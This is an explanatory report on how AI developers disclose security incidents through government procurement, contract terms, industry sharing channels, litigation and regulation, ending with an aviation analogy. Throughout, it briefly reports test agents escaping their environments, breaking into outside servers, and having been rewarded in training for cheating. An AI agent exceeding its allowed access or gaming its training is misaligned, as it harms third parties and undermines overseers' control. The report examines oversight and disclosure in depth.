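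Protesters usually fail when they question an agency's judgement without evidence like FCi's. National Law Review summarises a 2016 case in which GAO denied Booz Allen Hamilton's protest against the Navy's evaluation of offers for cybersecurity support. In a more recent dispute over an Army contract, GAO also denied a challenge to the finding that the winner was responsible, and complaints about conflicts of interest and unrealistically low costs.

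### Equifax and the US tax authority

In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax lost one government contract, received another after a huge data breach, and then had that one suspended. This order of events differs from how the episode is often remembered, as a breach that made a company lose a contract.

Equifax already provided the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) with a service for checking taxpayers' identities. According to GAO's *Equifax Information Services, LLC* (2017), the IRS asked the three national credit bureaus for new offers on 13 June and said it would choose the cheapest that met its technical requirements. Equifax bid $2,591,200 and Experian bid $795,200. The IRS found both offers acceptable and told Equifax on 30 June that Experian had won. Equifax protested on 7 July, arguing that Experian could not connect to the IRS's systems as required and did not offer every kind of check.

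Intruders reached the personal data of about 145 million Americans in the Equifax breach. Equifax discovered the breach only at the end of July and announced it on 7 September, so the breach could not have affected the choice of Experian, which was based on price.

The protest delayed the change of supplier, and at the end of September the IRS gave Equifax a three-month contract without competition to keep the service running. FedScoop's *GAO dismisses Equifax protest for controversial IRS contract* puts the contract's value at $7.25 million. That is almost three times what Equifax had offered to charge for a whole year, though the offer and the contract may have covered different amounts of work.

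Members of Congress were furious. According to Snopes (2017), IRS officials testified that they had to choose between this contract and cutting off millions of taxpayers from their records, including people in areas hit by hurricanes. They had also sent inspectors to Equifax to confirm that no IRS data was affected. But a GAO spokesman said the IRS did not have to give Equifax the contract, according to Nextgov's *GAO to IRS* (2017). The law lets an agency go ahead with a new supplier during a protest if the need is urgent enough.

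The IRS defended the contract until a second problem, in which software from an outside supplier began serving malware to visitors on Equifax's website. The IRS then suspended the contract, according to Washington Technology's *Equifax takes another hit with lost GAO decision* (2017).

On 16 October GAO denied the protest. It found that the IRS had tested Experian's connection a year earlier and that Equifax had misread the solicitation. GAO did not mention the breach in its decision. When Equifax cited the three-month contract as evidence, GAO replied that "each federal procurement stands on its own".

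So the breach hurt the company outside the formal evaluation. The IRS changed its mind because of political pressure and a second incident, after finding the first tolerable in its own inspection. An AI company that reports one contained incident could probably keep a government customer in the same way. It would be in a much worse position if outsiders then kept finding more incidents, as happened to OpenAI in September.

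### Exclusion in Europe and Britain

European public buyers decide whether to exclude a bidder under Article 57 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive. Britain replaced its version of those rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025 and does not cover most Scottish public bodies. Buyers can choose whether to exclude a bidder on the grounds in the table, although EU countries can require their buyers to do so.

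| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | Grave professional misconduct that makes the bidder's integrity questionable | Professional misconduct that brings the bidder's integrity into question |
| Poor performance | Significant or persistent failings under an earlier public contract that led to termination, damages or a similar sanction | A serious breach of an earlier public contract, or failure to improve after a proper opportunity |
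| Misrepresentation | Serious misrepresentation or withholding of information in the buyer's checks; negligently giving misleading information that could affect the award | Failing to provide requested information, or giving incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information, and gaining an unfair advantage |
| Time limit | Three years from the event | Generally five years |
| Defence | Proof of reliability through "self-cleaning" | Evidence that the problem is not continuing and is unlikely to recur |

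The poor performance ground does not cover an incident during a developer's internal tests, because no public contract was involved. Misconduct is a more plausible ground. In *Forposta* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that grave misconduct normally means wrongful intent or "negligence of a certain gravity". A faulty network setting that nobody had noticed would probably not meet that standard. A buyer could make a stronger case if staff had seen an alert and let the test go on. The buyer would have to prove misconduct by "appropriate means", and the company's own technical account is an obvious source of proof.

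The same account can help the company avoid exclusion. A bidder has the right to show that it is reliable again despite past misconduct, which is called self-cleaning. It must have paid for the damage or promised to, explained the facts fully by working with the investigating authorities, and taken concrete technical, organisational and staffing measures to prevent a repetition. A good post-mortem covers much of the last two conditions, though the company does not have to publish one. A buyer that rejects the evidence must give its reasons.

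A bidder must also cooperate with the buyer. In *Vossloh Laeis* (2018), a rail supplier that had taken part in a cartel refused to give a Munich utility the competition authority's decision against it. The utility was a victim of the cartel and could use the document to claim damages. The Court of Justice held that a buyer may still demand such evidence, but only as far as it strictly needs it to judge whether the self-cleaning worked. A bidder that withholds evidence about its incident to keep it from potential claimants may therefore lose the contract.

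Buyers must also make clear when they want this evidence. In *RTS infra* (2021), the court held that a bidder need not describe its self-cleaning measures in its offer unless national law or the tender documents require it. British buyers must also let a supplier make its case before excluding it. Bidders in both systems therefore have a firmer right to answer than under the rewritten American rules.

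### What contracts ask about incidents

Buyers use tenders to ask bidders about past incidents, and contract terms to set out what the winner must report in future. In both cases, what a company has to disclose depends heavily on how the buyer defines an incident.

#### US federal terms for AI

On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft AI clause that contracting officers would have had to put in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities covered by the rule (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The accounting and consulting firm BDO's summary, *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, lists a duty to report cybersecurity incidents to the US cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours. GSA could also have tested the systems itself, which would have made it less dependent on what developers chose to reveal. *AI for Government* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring,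 notes that the clause would also have overridden a seller's terms of service.

GSA replaced this draft on 17 June with a narrower one that would govern how contractors protect government data in large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*), so a seller with one repairable failure would be less likely to lose the contract immediately. Contractors could also keep trade secrets out of the documentation they hand over, so reporting to the government would expose less proprietary information.

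Broader reporting duties have also been proposed. The law firm Ward & Berry reports that the FAR proposals of June 2026 would set a standard 72-hour deadline for several kinds of security report. Contractors would have to report incidents involving controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive but not secret government data. Defence contracts have contained a similar 72-hour duty for years.

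A contract clause that requires a company to report only incidents involving government data would probably not have covered the ones Anthropic disclosed in July. An agency with such a clause could have been an Anthropic customer the whole time and still learned of the incidents from the company's blog.

#### Private buyers

A company buying software usually sends the seller a security questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance and several other organisations publish standard versions. The buyer typically asks whether the seller has had a breach in recent years, how it detects attacks and how soon it tells customers.

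Most of these questions cover only incidents in which the seller is the victim. "Has anyone gained unauthorised access to customer data?" is a sensible question for a cloud provider, but an AI developer whose agent broke into another company could truthfully answer no. In a comment that Defense One published, Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI said that every organisation using AI agents should ask whether its evaluation environment "is actually contained". A buyer could put this better question to the developer, and also ask whether any agent has acted on outside systems without permission, whether the developer has searched its old test records, and which outside firms run its tests.

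After the sale, contracts commonly require the supplier to report an incident within one to three days and let the customer audit the supplier or end the contract. European banks and insurers have less freedom to negotiate. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their technology contracts to include help from the supplier during an incident, and stronger audit and reporting terms for critical services. So a supplier may have told its largest customers about an incident long before it publishes anything, and those customers may be bidding against each other's suppliers or advising other buyers.

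### Why a false answer can cost more than the incident

A security failure is usually a matter of degree, and the bidder can repair it, but a false answer in a tender gives the buyer reason to doubt the rest of the offer. In the United States, a bidder can lose the award over a material misrepresentation if the agency relied on it. In the EU and Britain, such a misrepresentation is a separate ground for exclusion, so an authority can exclude a bidder for misdescribing an incident even if it would have excused the incident itself.

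The most expensive known example comes from a private contract, which the broadcaster Sky awarded to the IT company EDS in 2000 to build a customer service system. An English court found in 2010 that an EDS manager had lied in the bid about how carefully the company had worked out its timetable. The contract's £30 million limit on EDS's liability would have covered an honest miscalculation, but it did not apply to fraud. EDS's new owner, Hewlett-Packard, settled for £318 million. A supplier that lies about an incident also risks losing the protection of its liability limit.

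Concealment can also count against a company facing debarment, a ban on federal contracts that generally lasts up to three years. An official may impose one for several listed offences or for any other sufficiently serious cause. According to *FAR Overhaul*, the official should consider whether the contractor told the agency in good time, investigated fully and shared the results, cooperated, and fixed the problem. A company that kept quiet can't later get credit for telling the agency in good time, even if it cooperates. The Justice Department gives similar credit when it settles claims over poor security, as it did with Verizon in 2023.

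Unlike a bidder that lies about an incident, one that has published nothing and has not been asked may have broken no procurement rule. The standard federal certification covers matters such as convictions, certain charges and judgments, and unpaid taxes, but not security incidents. Contractors must disclose credible evidence of fraud and significant overpayments under their contracts, but Part 9 does not require them to disclose that an AI agent escaped from a test.

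### Two bidders with the same incident

In a hypothetical case, two AI companies, Alder and Birch, compete to supply a US agency with an agent that sorts benefit applications. Last spring, a test agent at each company got online by mistake and broke into a small firm's server. Nobody was hurt, the agents reached no personal data, and no law required a report. Both companies told the victim and repaired their test environments within a month. Alder then published a technical account, which described an alert its staff had missed, while Birch published nothing. Alder also let an outside reviewer check its repairs.

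The agency scores security out of 20. Without the incident, each company would get 16. An evaluator who knows about the incident deducts four points, then gives back two for repairs that an outsider has checked, or one for repairs that only the company vouches for.

| Stage | Alder | Birch, if nobody asks | Birch, if the agency asks and it answers fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Officer reads the account and records why the repairs suffice | Officer finds nothing to consider | Officer must judge the incident from Birch's answer |
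| Past performance | Unchanged, as no contract was affected | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Technical security | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Chance to answer | Puts its explanation in the offer | Has nothing to explain | Answers in writing, but cannot add new safeguards at this stage |
| Protest if it wins | Rival can cite the account; the officer's written reasons are the defence | Rival probably does not know | Rival may not see the answer; the officer has considered it |

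If the agency doesn't ask about incidents, Birch leads by two points only because it stayed silent. If the agency does ask, Alder leads by one. The weights could easily be different, and an agency that cared little about outside review would score the two the same.

Suppose the agency asks every bidder to describe any time in the past three years that its AI systems entered another organisation's systems without permission, including during tests. Birch could reply in four ways.

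Birch can answer the agency fully without telling the public, because the agency generally may not release information it gathers to judge a bidder's responsibility, subject to the freedom of information rules. If Birch promised confidentiality, it may have to leave out the victim's name, and it should tell the agency if it does.

If Birch replies that no customer data was affected, that would be true, but it would not answer the question and could lead the agency to conclude that nothing happened. A European buyer could treat the reply as misleading or as withholding information. An American buyer that relied on it could treat it as a misrepresentation.

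Refusing to answer is safer than lying, but it is unlikely to win the contract because the bidder has to prove that it is fit.

Finally, Birch can lie and say no. Suppose the contract is worth $10 million in profit and the lie raises Birch's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, which is worth $1 million on average. If the lie is exposed, Birch loses other government work worth $30 million, plus the contract if it won it, for an average loss of $35 million. The lie therefore loses money on average once the chance of exposure is above about 3%. The victim, Birch's own staff and anyone who helped with the investigation all know about the incident, and any of them could talk during the years the contract runs.

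Suppose Birch wins and Alder learns of the incident from one of those people. Alder has ten days from then to protest to GAO. If Birch lied, Alder can argue that the agency relied on a false statement. If the agency never asked, Alder's case is weak, because an officer cannot have ignored information that was not available. Alder would then have lost two points for publishing, with little recourse. The agency could have prevented this by asking both bidders the same question.

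## When is a closed channel better than a public account?

Alder, the invented bidder that lost two points for publishing, could have warned other AI companies privately through a closed channel, where a limited group shares incident information under agreed rules. A closed channel works best when only a few identifiable organisations can act on the information, or when attackers could use that information before anyone has repaired the weakness. In the United States, it can also bring legal protection that a blog post lacks. However, customers, and sometimes even victims, learn nothing unless a member of the group tells them.

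### The laboratories' own agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange safety information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Their experts and lawyers had spent a year working out the agreement's scope.

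Under the agreement, members can share three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The second is threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include skill at hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

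A company that receives such information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. Anthropic could use a warning from OpenAI to design a test, but not to make a product more attractive. This restriction reduces the competitive harm that sharing can cause. The narrow scope also lowers the risk of violating antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from exchanging commercially sensitive plans.

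Some evidence suggests that members use the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any. The full agreement is not public, as a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out, so outsiders do not know whether or how the Forum enforces it.

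All four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's test environment belong to the Forum, but nobody has reported that a warning reached Anthropic through the Forum before OpenAI's public announcement. The agreement may not have failed, because OpenAI's leaders recognised the attack only two days before announcing it. A faulty network setting at a supplier is also hard to place in any of the three categories, though what the models did once online would fit the third.

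### Sector centres and government schemes

Banks, hospitals, water companies and other operators of essential services have had information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) for much longer, some since the late 1990s. A member sends in an attacker's address or a description of an attack, and the centre's analysts check it and pass it on to the other members, often without the sender's name.

The sender usually attaches a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, an international standard for how widely recipients may share information. Recipients may not share red information with anyone else. They may share amber information within their own organisation and with clients who need it. They may share green information within the wider community, but not publicly. Anyone may publish information marked clear, such as the WaterISAC security bulletin in the notes to Gate 15's *Weekly Security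 Sprint EP 173. Information Sharing, Strategies, and AI* (2026). The labels are not legally binding unless the members also sign a contract, so they depend on trust.

AI has no such centre yet. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told three federal bodies to set up an AI-ISAC. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that officials were still discussing in February 2026 how to avoid duplicating what companies already had. By early December, there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

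The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises with AI companies and other partners. Its checklists cover what to send CISA about an AI incident or vulnerability, including how the company found the problem, which systems it affected and which traffic-light label applies. CISA then checks the information, compares it with other reports and passes it to partners who can use it. Reporting is voluntary, and there are no public figures on how many AI incidents companies have reported this way.

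CISA's position has become less clear. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was absent from the AI security task force President Trump announced in October 2026. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

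#### Gold Eagle

The newest government channel handles software flaws. A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Companies report flaws, many of them found by AI, through a platform that officials built with Carnegie Mellon University. The clearinghouse verifies the flaws, decides which are most urgent and distributes information about repairs. It was already receiving reports when it launched, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

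Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, and the administration did not explain at launch how it would protect sensitive data, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted. A month later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle was built for information like the eight flaws that OpenAI reported in Artifactory, not for an account of staff dismissing an alert.

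#### MITRE and SAFE

MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the public catalogue of software flaws, launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with more than a dozen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Companies submit incidents through a web form, and MITRE anonymises them before sharing them with trusted members. MITRE also keeps a public collection of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, so a confidential report can eventually contribute to public guidance. MITRE is not known to have published the number of incidents submitted.

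*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a larger scheme, which was still a proposal in August. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, was proposed by an alliance of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia had started a week earlier. Members would confidentially report incidents and near misses, promptly notify anyone affected, and review together what went wrong. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules. Under the draft, no single vendor could control the findings, which is important because a chip maker's alliance is promoting the scheme.

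#### Telling the maker first

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The finder and the maker agree on a publication date, and a coordinator such as CERT can step in if they disagree or if many products share the flaw. CERT's default deadline is 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90. OpenAI followed this pattern with JFrog's Artifactory, which it named publicly about three weeks after first telling JFrog of a flaw.

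The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry and guarantees that the public will eventually find out. No other channel described here is known to have a deadline. But the method is poorly suited to problems with an agent's behaviour. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when a model uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue". He expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tries to break out and fails never makes the news.

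| Channel | Who takes part | Anonymity and onward sharing | Working in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers in the pilot | Recipients may use information only for safety and security; rules on naming the sender are not public | Yes |
| Sector centres (ISACs) | Operators in one sector, such as water or finance | Often anonymous; traffic-light labels | Yes, but none for AI |
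| CISA's AI playbook | Any company that volunteers | Sender chooses a traffic-light label | Guidance published; number of AI reports unknown |
| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, AI developers, open-source groups, infrastructure operators | Data protection unspecified at launch | Yes, for software flaws |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Contributing companies | MITRE removes identifying details | Launched in 2024; number of reports unknown |
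| SAFE | Proposed by an alliance of more than 120 organisations | Confidential | No public launch known |
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Finder, software maker, sometimes a coordinator | Private until a fix or deadline; finder usually credited | Yes |

### What plaintiffs and regulators can use

A company that publishes a technical account cannot choose who quotes it. Under the US federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it, despite the usual limits on second-hand evidence. California, for example, sued OpenAI less than three months after the company described its missed alerts in detail. The state was investigating the attack anyway and might have sued without the report, but OpenAI had published facts that the state would otherwise have had to uncover itself.

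Repairs are safer to describe than missed warnings, because federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an incident to prove that the company was negligent. The plaintiff can still use the repair to show that a fix was possible if the company denies it.

Silence does not keep the facts out of court either. Anyone who sues the company can demand its internal records. The company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and documents prepared because it expected litigation, but not the underlying facts. After a breach, many companies have a law firm hire the forensic investigators, hoping the report will count as preparation for litigation.

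#### Capital One and Clark Hill

In 2019 an intruder stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank's law firm commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant, and customers who had sued asked to see it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, concluding that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report without any lawsuit. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work before the breach, and first paid for the investigation from a business budget. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

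Clark Hill, an American law firm, lost a similar dispute in Washington in January 2021. Hackers had taken files about a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, who sued. The firm said it had run two investigations, an ordinary one to restore its systems and a confidential one for its lawyers. The judge found little sign that the two were separate. Only the supposedly confidential one had produced a full written report. That report included advice on improving security, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

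Companies have won such disputes when the investigations were really separate. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target had one team investigate for the payment-card companies and another advise its lawyers. A court in Minnesota let Target keep most of the second team's work confidential.

These rulings discourage companies from learning from their incidents. The more widely a company circulates a forensic report, and the more practical advice the report contains, the weaker the claim that it was written for a lawsuit. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a final report. OpenAI had CrowdStrike assist its lawyers. This may protect CrowdStrike's findings in court, but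 it also gives OpenAI a reason not to show them to other developers, even in confidence.

#### The SolarWinds case

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023, almost three years after the company revealed that attackers had tampered with its software. The SEC accused them of misleading investors before and after the attack. In July 2024 a New York judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the company's first announcements of the attack. He found that those claims relied on hindsight, because SolarWinds was still early in its investigation when it made the announcements.

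The judge let one important claim go ahead, about a statement SolarWinds had published on its website years before the attack became known. The statement praised the company's password rules and access controls, while internal messages described serious weaknesses in both. The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025. SolarWinds settled a separate suit by private investors for $26 million.

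So the greater legal danger came from boasting before the incident, and the early notices, though incomplete, survived legal challenge. That is encouraging for staged disclosure, but only if the first notice is honest about what the company knows. In October 2024 the SEC fined four SolarWinds customers (Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast) a total of about $7 million for playing down how the same attack had affected them. Avaya, for example, had mentioned access to a limited number of emails when it knew the attacker had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

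#### The Federal Trade Commission

US consumer-protection law allows a regulator to compare a company's public statements with its private records. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

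The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A detailed public post-mortem can draw its attention to an incident, but it also makes a charge of deception harder to sustain, because the company has told its customers what happened. A company that told only a closed group would have less protection if it kept calling its products safe. The FTC can also demand a company's records of an incident, no matter who else has received them. By early December, the FTC had not announced charges against either company.

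### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA) to reduce companies' fear of being sued for sharing threat information. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's methods or the weakness used, and "defensive measures", such as a detection rule. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

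A company that follows the rules of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 cannot be sued for sharing information under it. The Act also gives private companies limited antitrust protection when they exchange this information, according to APPA, the public power utilities' association. When a company sends the information to the federal government, the public cannot obtain it under freedom of information law, and the company keeps any legal privilege that applied, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* mentions that regulators also face limits on using the information against the company.

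These protections leave large gaps for an AI developer. They do not excuse the incident, so a victim of an escaped agent can still sue over the damage. Threat indicators clearly include how an agent broke into a server, but probably not how training had rewarded the agent for cheating, or most of what other laboratories would want to know about its reasoning. The rule that preserves legal privilege applies to information sent to the government, so a company that showed a confidential forensic report to its competitors could lose the privilege.

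The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. The original law expired at the end of September 2025 and has since been extended for short periods, with gaps between some of them.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force under its original ten-year term |
| From 1 October 2025 | Lapsed until Congress renewed it in November |
| Until 30 January 2026 | In force under the first extension |
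| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force again after a gap of a few days |
| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under a September stopgap |

DiMolfetta (2026) reported the September stopgap in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On 8 December the House of Representatives introduced another bill that would extend the Act and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Trump administration wants a long renewal, and industry groups want one that lasts to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). He is due to give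 up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. A lawyer who approves a sharing agreement today has to consider what happens if the Act has lapsed when the next incident happens. Companies can still share during a lapse, and contracts like the Forum's remain valid, but they then depend on ordinary law, which makes the risk harder to predict.

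### Irregular's private warning

Irregular's warning to its clients in late July 2026 shows that a closed channel can work well. The fault was in one company's test environment, and the developers using it were the ones who had to stop their tests and search their records. Irregular knew who they were and could contact them directly, so a public notice would have done little to speed up the repair.

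But the private warning was possible only because OpenAI's public announcement had prompted Anthropic's search. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face and JFrog, the four developers might not have learned of the fault until a victim complained.

The warning also came with no known date for publication, and Google's involvement was not reported for about seven weeks. During that time, according to Constantin, the press treated the cases as separate breakouts by different models. Customers comparing AI developers were therefore misled, and other testing firms did not know that the same setup error had caused all the cases. Irregular could hardly have corrected this alone without exposing its clients. If everyone had agreed to publish within, say, 30 days, there would have been time to notify the victims, and no company would have gained an advantage by staying silent.

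### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Although nobody had broken into anything, the companies had to decide how much to tell the public, as they would after an AI security incident, and far more was at stake.

Both companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their own methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They disclosed that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also announced that they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

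The case for secrecy is much stronger here than for Artifactory. JFrog could repair its product within weeks, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and some old equipment will never be updated. A standard 90-day disclosure deadline would expire long before most users were safe. Defenders can also act without knowing the method, because the advice would be to move to the new standards sooner, whatever the mathematics turned out to be.

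Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when it described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the findings did not affect any systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such an attack is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody outside the small group with access can test the December findings this way.

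#### A week of rumours

Partial secrecy also caused problems. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published separate work on a theoretical attack on the new standards. On Wednesday the National Security Agency cited private information from AI companies in calling for an immediate move to those standards, but said in a joint statement the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose.

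Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described how a lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies' joint statement on Saturday answered some of this. Publishing the same few paragraphs on Wednesday would have revealed nothing more about the method and might have prevented much of the alarm. The companies were presumably waiting for the government to agree to the wording.

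The companies could not have ended the speculation completely, because attackers could have used a list of safe algorithms to work out, by elimination, where to look. They could perhaps have ruled out the worst rumours. Instead, the *Financial Times* soon ruled out one of them, citing leaked information that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Outsiders cannot assess other parts of the statement. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they withheld the dates that would show it. They also used the statement to argue against limits on their cryptographic research, which both have an interest in avoiding. The only outside check so far came from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new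 encryption threat*. Confirmation from a second government is better than none, but the agency also learned of the work through a closed channel and showed the public no evidence.

### Outsiders, checks and incentives

Closed channels exclude many of the people who need the information. The Frontier Model Forum's pilot does not include Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known attack, or Z.ai, whose model helped investigate it. University researchers and small developers are also excluded, although they may run the same tests with fewer staff to supervise them.

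The Forum replies that members share more when the group is small and its purpose narrow. It warns that trust disappears quickly if members fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. The Forum also plans to admit other developers and to explore sharing with governments. But each new member makes a leak more likely, so a group large enough to include everyone who could benefit would lose much of its appeal. It may be better for the small group to publish guidance without the sensitive details, as in the SAFE proposal.

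The lack of a public check is harder to answer. Members of a closed group may agree that an incident was minor, and nobody else can object. Outsiders found the German wiki posts and other activity by OpenAI's agents from evidence on the open internet. They didn't need OpenAI's technical report for this, but they could compare their findings with it only because OpenAI had published it. Reviewers such as METR partly solve this problem, within the limits the company sets.

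Members are also tempted to free-ride, as in Gordon and colleagues' model, though a small group can at least notice who never contributes. Another advantage, according to the participant in the online discussion about the Forum, is that a laboratory's lawyers and press officers may approve a message to other laboratories that they would never let it publish. If so, the alternative to a private warning is often no warning.

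The two can also interfere with each other. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme obliges them to report to a regulator. That is probably true, but it is also convenient for the Forum's members, because the same argument can be used to resist almost any reporting duty.

### Would aviation's system work for AI?

Supporters of confidential reporting often cite aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots through an internal scheme, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

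The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the authorities about urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports.

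An AI version could collect the near misses that Krell considers most valuable. Aviation's use of an independent host is worth copying, because pilots did not trust the scheme when the regulator first tried to run it. But aviation's promise of leniency protects individuals who risk losing their licences. AI engineers need no licence, and their main risk in reporting an escaped agent is losing their job or breaking a confidentiality agreement, which a regulator's leniency would not prevent. The evidence is also in the company's logs, so a useful report usually requires the company's consent.

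Anonymity would also be much harder to preserve for AI developers than for flight crews. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports every day, so a report without names could come from any of them. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and each runs them in its own way, so a reader who knew the industry could probably identify the developer behind an anonymous report as easily as an analyst identified JFrog in July.

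Aviation reports also have few hostile readers. A description of a confusing airport approach helps pilots and is of little use to anyone else, but a description of how an AI agent escaped could help an attacker. An AI incident database would therefore have to leave out more, which would make it less useful to honest readers.

Aviation and AI differ most in how they handle serious cases. Aviation's confidential system does not cover accidents or crimes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, can compel companies to provide evidence, and publishes its findings. AI has no equivalent. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which wrote the report on Microsoft, came closest, but it could not compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. If AI companies adopted only the confidential half of aviation's system, the public would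 still depend on them, or on reporters and courts, for an account of the worst incidents.
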